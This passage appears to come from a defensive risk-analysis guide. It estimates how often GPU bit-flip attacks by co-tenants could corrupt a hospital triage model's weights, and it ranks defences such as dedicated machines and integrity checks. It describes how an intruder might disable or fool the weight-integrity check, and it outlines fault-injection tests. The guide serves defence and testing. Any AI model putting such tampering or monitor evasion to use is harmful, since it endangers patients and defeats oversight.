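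FRAME does not cover hardware. None of its feasibility questions is about shared machines, memory or firmware, and the team did not include these terms in the searches it used to collect papers. The closest question is about how secure the model's parameters are against unauthorised changes, with malicious updates as the example. A hospital could answer "very insecure" because of Rowhammer, but FRAME would then use success rates for a different kind of attack. The answer also appears to affect only the results for attacks that change a chosen subset of the model's answers, so the results would leave out a bit flip that ruins every answer. FRAME is still useful for the branches of the tree that concern the model's inputs and training data, but the analyst has to add the hardware branches separately.

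### A triage assistant on shared GPUs

Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on rented RTX A6000 cards that it shares with other customers through time-slicing. Every input in this calculation is an invented assumption, chosen to show the method:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Attempts by other tenants to corrupt a model at this provider | 2 a year |
| Chance that the attacker shares a GPU with the assistant | 0.1 |
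| Chance of a useful flip, one that changes the advice without making it nonsense | 0.3 |
| Chance that nobody detects it before it affects a patient | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 harmful corruptions a year, or one about every 33 years on average. The chance of at least one over ten years is about 26 per cent.

The hospital is considering two defences. Dedicated machines would cut the chance of sharing to 0.01. Some risk would remain because the provider might send extra work to shared machines at busy times, or somebody might change a setting. An integrity check, which regularly compares the weights in memory with a trusted checksum, would cut the chance of non-detection to 0.05.

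| Defences | Sharing | Non-detection | Harmful corruptions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Dedicated machines | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Integrity check | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Both, if independent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Both, if half of successful attacks disable the check | 0.01 | 0.275 | 0.00165 |

### Shared causes of failure

The table's last row differs from the one above it because a single event can defeat two protections. An attacker who flips bits in GPU memory may then take over the host, as Lin and colleagues did, and can switch off a check that runs there.

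Suppose half of the successful attacks go on to take over the host. In those cases the check does nothing, and the chance of non-detection returns to 0.5, since staff may still notice strange advice. In the other half it stays at 0.05. The average is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

The risk with both defences is then 0.00165 a year, 5.5 times the figure that assumes independence. For a hospital that already has dedicated machines, adding the check removes 45 per cent of the remaining risk instead of 90 per cent.

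A shared cause can be accidental. If one settings file controls both the dedicated machines and the check, a mistake in it can turn off both. If both are off for 1 per cent of the year, which is less than four days, the yearly rate is 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.0006, double the rate when both are always on.

To find such causes, the analyst can list what each defence depends on: the machine it runs on, the accounts that can change it, the settings file, the network and the supplier. Anything listed under two defences is a possible shared cause. The hospital could remove one of them by sending test questions with known answers from a separate server. An intruder on the model's host could still recognise the questions and answer them correctly, but that takes more work than stopping a program.

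### From corruptions to patients

The number of people harmed depends on how often corruptions happen and how many dangerous delays each one causes. Suppose the assistant advises on 200 patients a day, a corruption goes unnoticed for one day, 1 per cent of the advice is dangerously wrong in that time, and nurses catch three errors in four. One corruption then causes, on average, 200 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.5 dangerous delays. At 0.03 corruptions a year, that is 0.015 delays a year.

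If the uncorrupted model gives dangerously wrong advice to one patient in 1,000, the same nurses would miss about 18 errors a year. On these figures, ordinary mistakes do more than 1,000 times as much harm as flipped bits, and the hospital would help more patients by improving the model or giving nurses more time to check its advice.

There are two reasons not to stop there. First, an attacker can choose a victim, while ordinary errors fall more or less at random. Second, an attacker who takes over the host may also reach patients' records, a risk that belongs in a separate tree with its own impact. A hospital that considered only wrong advice would probably spend too little protecting the host.

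### How long an attacker can keep the service down

Error correction turns most double flips into crashes, which a hostile tenant can use to interrupt the service. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused an average of 23.5 fatal errors for each memory bank they hammered for a day. That is one every 24 / 23.5 = 1.02 hours. They take the recovery time, 0.3 hours, from an earlier study of GPU failures. The service therefore runs for 1.02 hours, stops for 0.3, and starts again, so the share of time it is down is

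0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 0.227

This is about 23 per cent, or five and a half hours a day. It is less than the seven hours you get by multiplying 23.5 errors by 0.3 hours, because the attacker can't cause another error while the GPU is down.

The result depends heavily on recovery time. The same attack would cause about 8 per cent downtime if the hospital's provider could restore service in five minutes, and 66 per cent if recovery took two hours. The result also depends on the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 would have a fatal error every 20 minutes, which would mean 47 per cent downtime if recovery took 18 minutes.

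These figures hold only if the attacker can return to the same card after every reset. A provider that moved the tenant elsewhere after three crashes would limit the hospital's loss to about an hour. Unlike the A6000, server GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine a memory error to the program that triggered it, so other tenants' programs keep running.

### Ranking the defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4, considering engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and the effect on users. Level 1 is a small change to settings by one engineer, and level 4 is a programme across the whole organisation. The levels here are judgements for the invented hospital:

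| Defence | Cost level | Paths it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 1 | Single flips, whether accidental or deliberate | Triple flips, crashes |
| IOMMU on and driver up to date | 1 | Some routes from the GPU to the host | Damage to data in GPU memory |
| Management network closed to tenants and the internet | 2 | Remote attacks on management controllers | Attacks from a host the intruder already controls |
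| Integrity check | 2 | Unnoticed changes to weights, from any cause | Changed library code, an intruder who disables the check |
| Dedicated machines | 3 | Most attacks by co-tenants, including crashes and spying | The hospital's own software, firmware, suppliers |
| Nurse confirms every low-priority rating | 3 | Wrong advice from any cause | Theft of data, loss of service |

Error correction comes first because it is a single setting, but it uses 6.25 per cent of memory and reduces speed by up to 10 per cent. It leaves an A6000 with 45 gigabytes, so a model that needs 46, including its stored conversations, no longer fits. A service that keeps ten GPUs fully busy would need 12 after a 10 per cent slowdown, since 10 / 0.9 is slightly more than 11.

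For the more expensive defences, the hospital can compare cost with risk removed. Suppose the integrity check costs £5,000 a year and dedicated machines cost an extra £40,000. If half of successful attacks disable the check, the check alone reduces corruptions from 0.03 to 0.0165 a year, at about £370,000 for each corruption prevented. Dedicated machines alone reduce them to 0.003, at about £1.5 million each, so the check is the better first purchase even though it prevents fewer corruptions.

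The analyst should repeat the calculation after each purchase, because each defence leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Once the check is in place, dedicated machines cost about £2.7 million for each corruption prevented. That may still be worth paying, particularly as dedicated machines also stop co-tenants from causing crashes or spying, and the £2.7 million figure doesn't count those benefits.

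The two defences can't reduce the total risk below what comes from the branches of the tree they don't affect. If the route through the management controller adds 0.01 corruptions a year and neither defence affects it, the total with both in place is still about 0.012. Most of the remaining risk comes from the controller, so further spending should go towards protecting it.

### Varying the weakest assumptions

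Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most. With no defences in place, the results are:

| Assumption | Range tried | Harmful corruptions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.1 to 10 | 0.0015 to 0.15 |
| Chance of sharing a GPU | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.006 to 0.15 |
| Chance of a useful flip | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.005 to 0.09 |
| Chance of non-detection | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.012 to 0.054 |

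The rate ranges from one corruption in 50,000 years, if every assumption is at its lowest, to four a year, if every assumption is at its highest. Reporting only the figure of 0.03 would hide this range.

The hospital can narrow some of the ranges by asking the provider how many tenants use each card and by testing its own detection. The chance of a useful flip depends largely on error correction. A value near 0.9 is plausible with error correction off, and a much lower one with it on. The number of attempts is the least certain input, because the attacks are new and nobody publishes a count.

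When an input is this uncertain, working backwards from an acceptable level of risk is often better. Suppose the hospital will accept one harmful corruption in 100 years. With no defences, it exceeds that rate if there are more than 0.67 attempts a year. With dedicated machines the threshold rises to 6.7 attempts, and with both defences, allowing for the shared cause, it is about 12. The managers then only have to judge whether 12 attempts a year is believable, which is easier than choosing an exact number.

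The calculation also assumes that each attacker tries only once, with a one in ten chance of landing on the right GPU. An attacker targeting this hospital could keep renting machines, and after ten tries the chance of having shared a GPU with the assistant would be about 65 per cent. The yearly rate would then be about 0.2 instead of 0.03. An analyst who expects targeted attacks should count whole campaigns and estimate the chance of success for each.

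### Testing defences by causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces an error to see how the system responds. The tester needs written permission from whoever owns the machine and whoever runs the service. If the hardware is rented, the tester usually needs the provider's consent too. The safest place to test is a separate server with the same software, a copy of the model and no real patients' data.

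The tester can use a test program that already has access to the weights to change one value directly, without hammering memory. This has the same effect on the model as a real flip. Real hammering could corrupt other customers' data and use up the card's spare rows, so it should be done only on an isolated machine that the tester owns.

A useful series of tests starts with a large change to one weight, then a moderate change to a weight in the last layer, which is closer to what a backdoor would need. The tester then alters a copy of the library code, stops the checking program, and cuts its network connection. Stopping the checker is perhaps the most revealing test, because many systems raise an alarm when a check fails but do nothing when the check never runs, and an intruder on the host would exploit that gap. Each time, the tester records whether an alarm went off, how long it took,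 whether the assistant kept giving advice in the meantime, and whether staff restored the right version of the model.

To support the assumption that the check misses no more than 5 per cent of changes, the hospital needs about 59 injections without a miss, because a check with a 5 per cent miss rate would catch all 59 only about 5 per cent of the time. The injected changes should resemble those an attacker would choose, because catching 59 huge errors would show very little about whether the check catches subtle ones.

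Detection must also be fast, because the triage calculation counts a change as detected only if somebody finds it before it affects a patient. If a check runs every T hours and a wrong rating occurs every m hours on average, the chance that a patient is affected before the check finds the change is roughly T / (2m) when T is much smaller than m. With 200 patients a day and 1 per cent of ratings wrong, m is 12 hours, so keeping that chance to 0.05 requires a check at least every 72 minutes. If every rating were wrong, the check would have to run about every 43 seconds, although nurses would probably notice first.

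### What to monitor and when to start again

The hospital should monitor what its calculation depends on, mainly the GPU settings already on its system map and the time of the last completed integrity check. The provider should watch the error counters and record which tenants were using a card at each crash. If a tenant uses a card a fifth of the time but was using it during all five crashes, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 3,000.

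The driver also logs where in memory each fatal error occurred. Accidental errors should be fairly scattered, so several in the same bank within a day would be suspicious. Lin and colleagues found that an ordinary user can read the corrected-error count to learn whether a flip has worked. Hiding the error counters from tenants would help only a little, because they also found that a GPU program takes longer to finish when the hardware corrects an error during the run, about 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5.

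Schneier points out that the values in an attack tree change over time and that a new vulnerability calls for a fresh calculation. In early 2026, for example, an analyst might have given an attacker a 0.001 chance of a useful flip on an A6000 with error correction on. After the GPUThor paper appeared in August, 0.05 might have been more reasonable. The hospital's estimated risk would have risen 50-fold without any change at the hospital.

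The hospital should therefore recalculate the risk when a new attack affects its cards, when the provider changes the hardware, driver or sharing mode, after any unexplained crash or failed test, and at least once a year. It rarely has to redraw the whole tree, and updating one branch may take less than an hour if each number has its date and source beside it.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

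A sceptic could fairly say that these calculations rest on made-up numbers. Nobody knows how many people will try to corrupt a triage model next year. Multiplying four guesses produces a figure such as 0.00165 that looks like a measurement, and an analyst under pressure can reach almost any answer by adjusting the inputs. The tree also omits attacks that nobody has thought of.

Much of this is right. The yearly total is weak evidence that a system is safe, and nobody should report it to three significant figures in a safety case. Omitted attacks are the most serious problem, because varying the inputs can't reveal a missing branch.

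The comparison between defences is more reliable than the total. The number of attempts multiplies every row of the hospital's table equally, so it can't change which defence removes more of this risk. The order does depend on whether an intruder can disable the check, which was easy to miss until the calculation required a number for it. A hospital that refuses to estimate anything still has to decide whether to pay for dedicated machines, and that decision depends on unwritten versions of the same guesses.

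Writing guesses down also lets reviewers see where they disagree. A tester can settle some disagreements in an afternoon, such as whether the integrity check would survive a takeover of the host. But no test will settle whether to expect two attempts next year or 20, and the analyst should note that beside the number.
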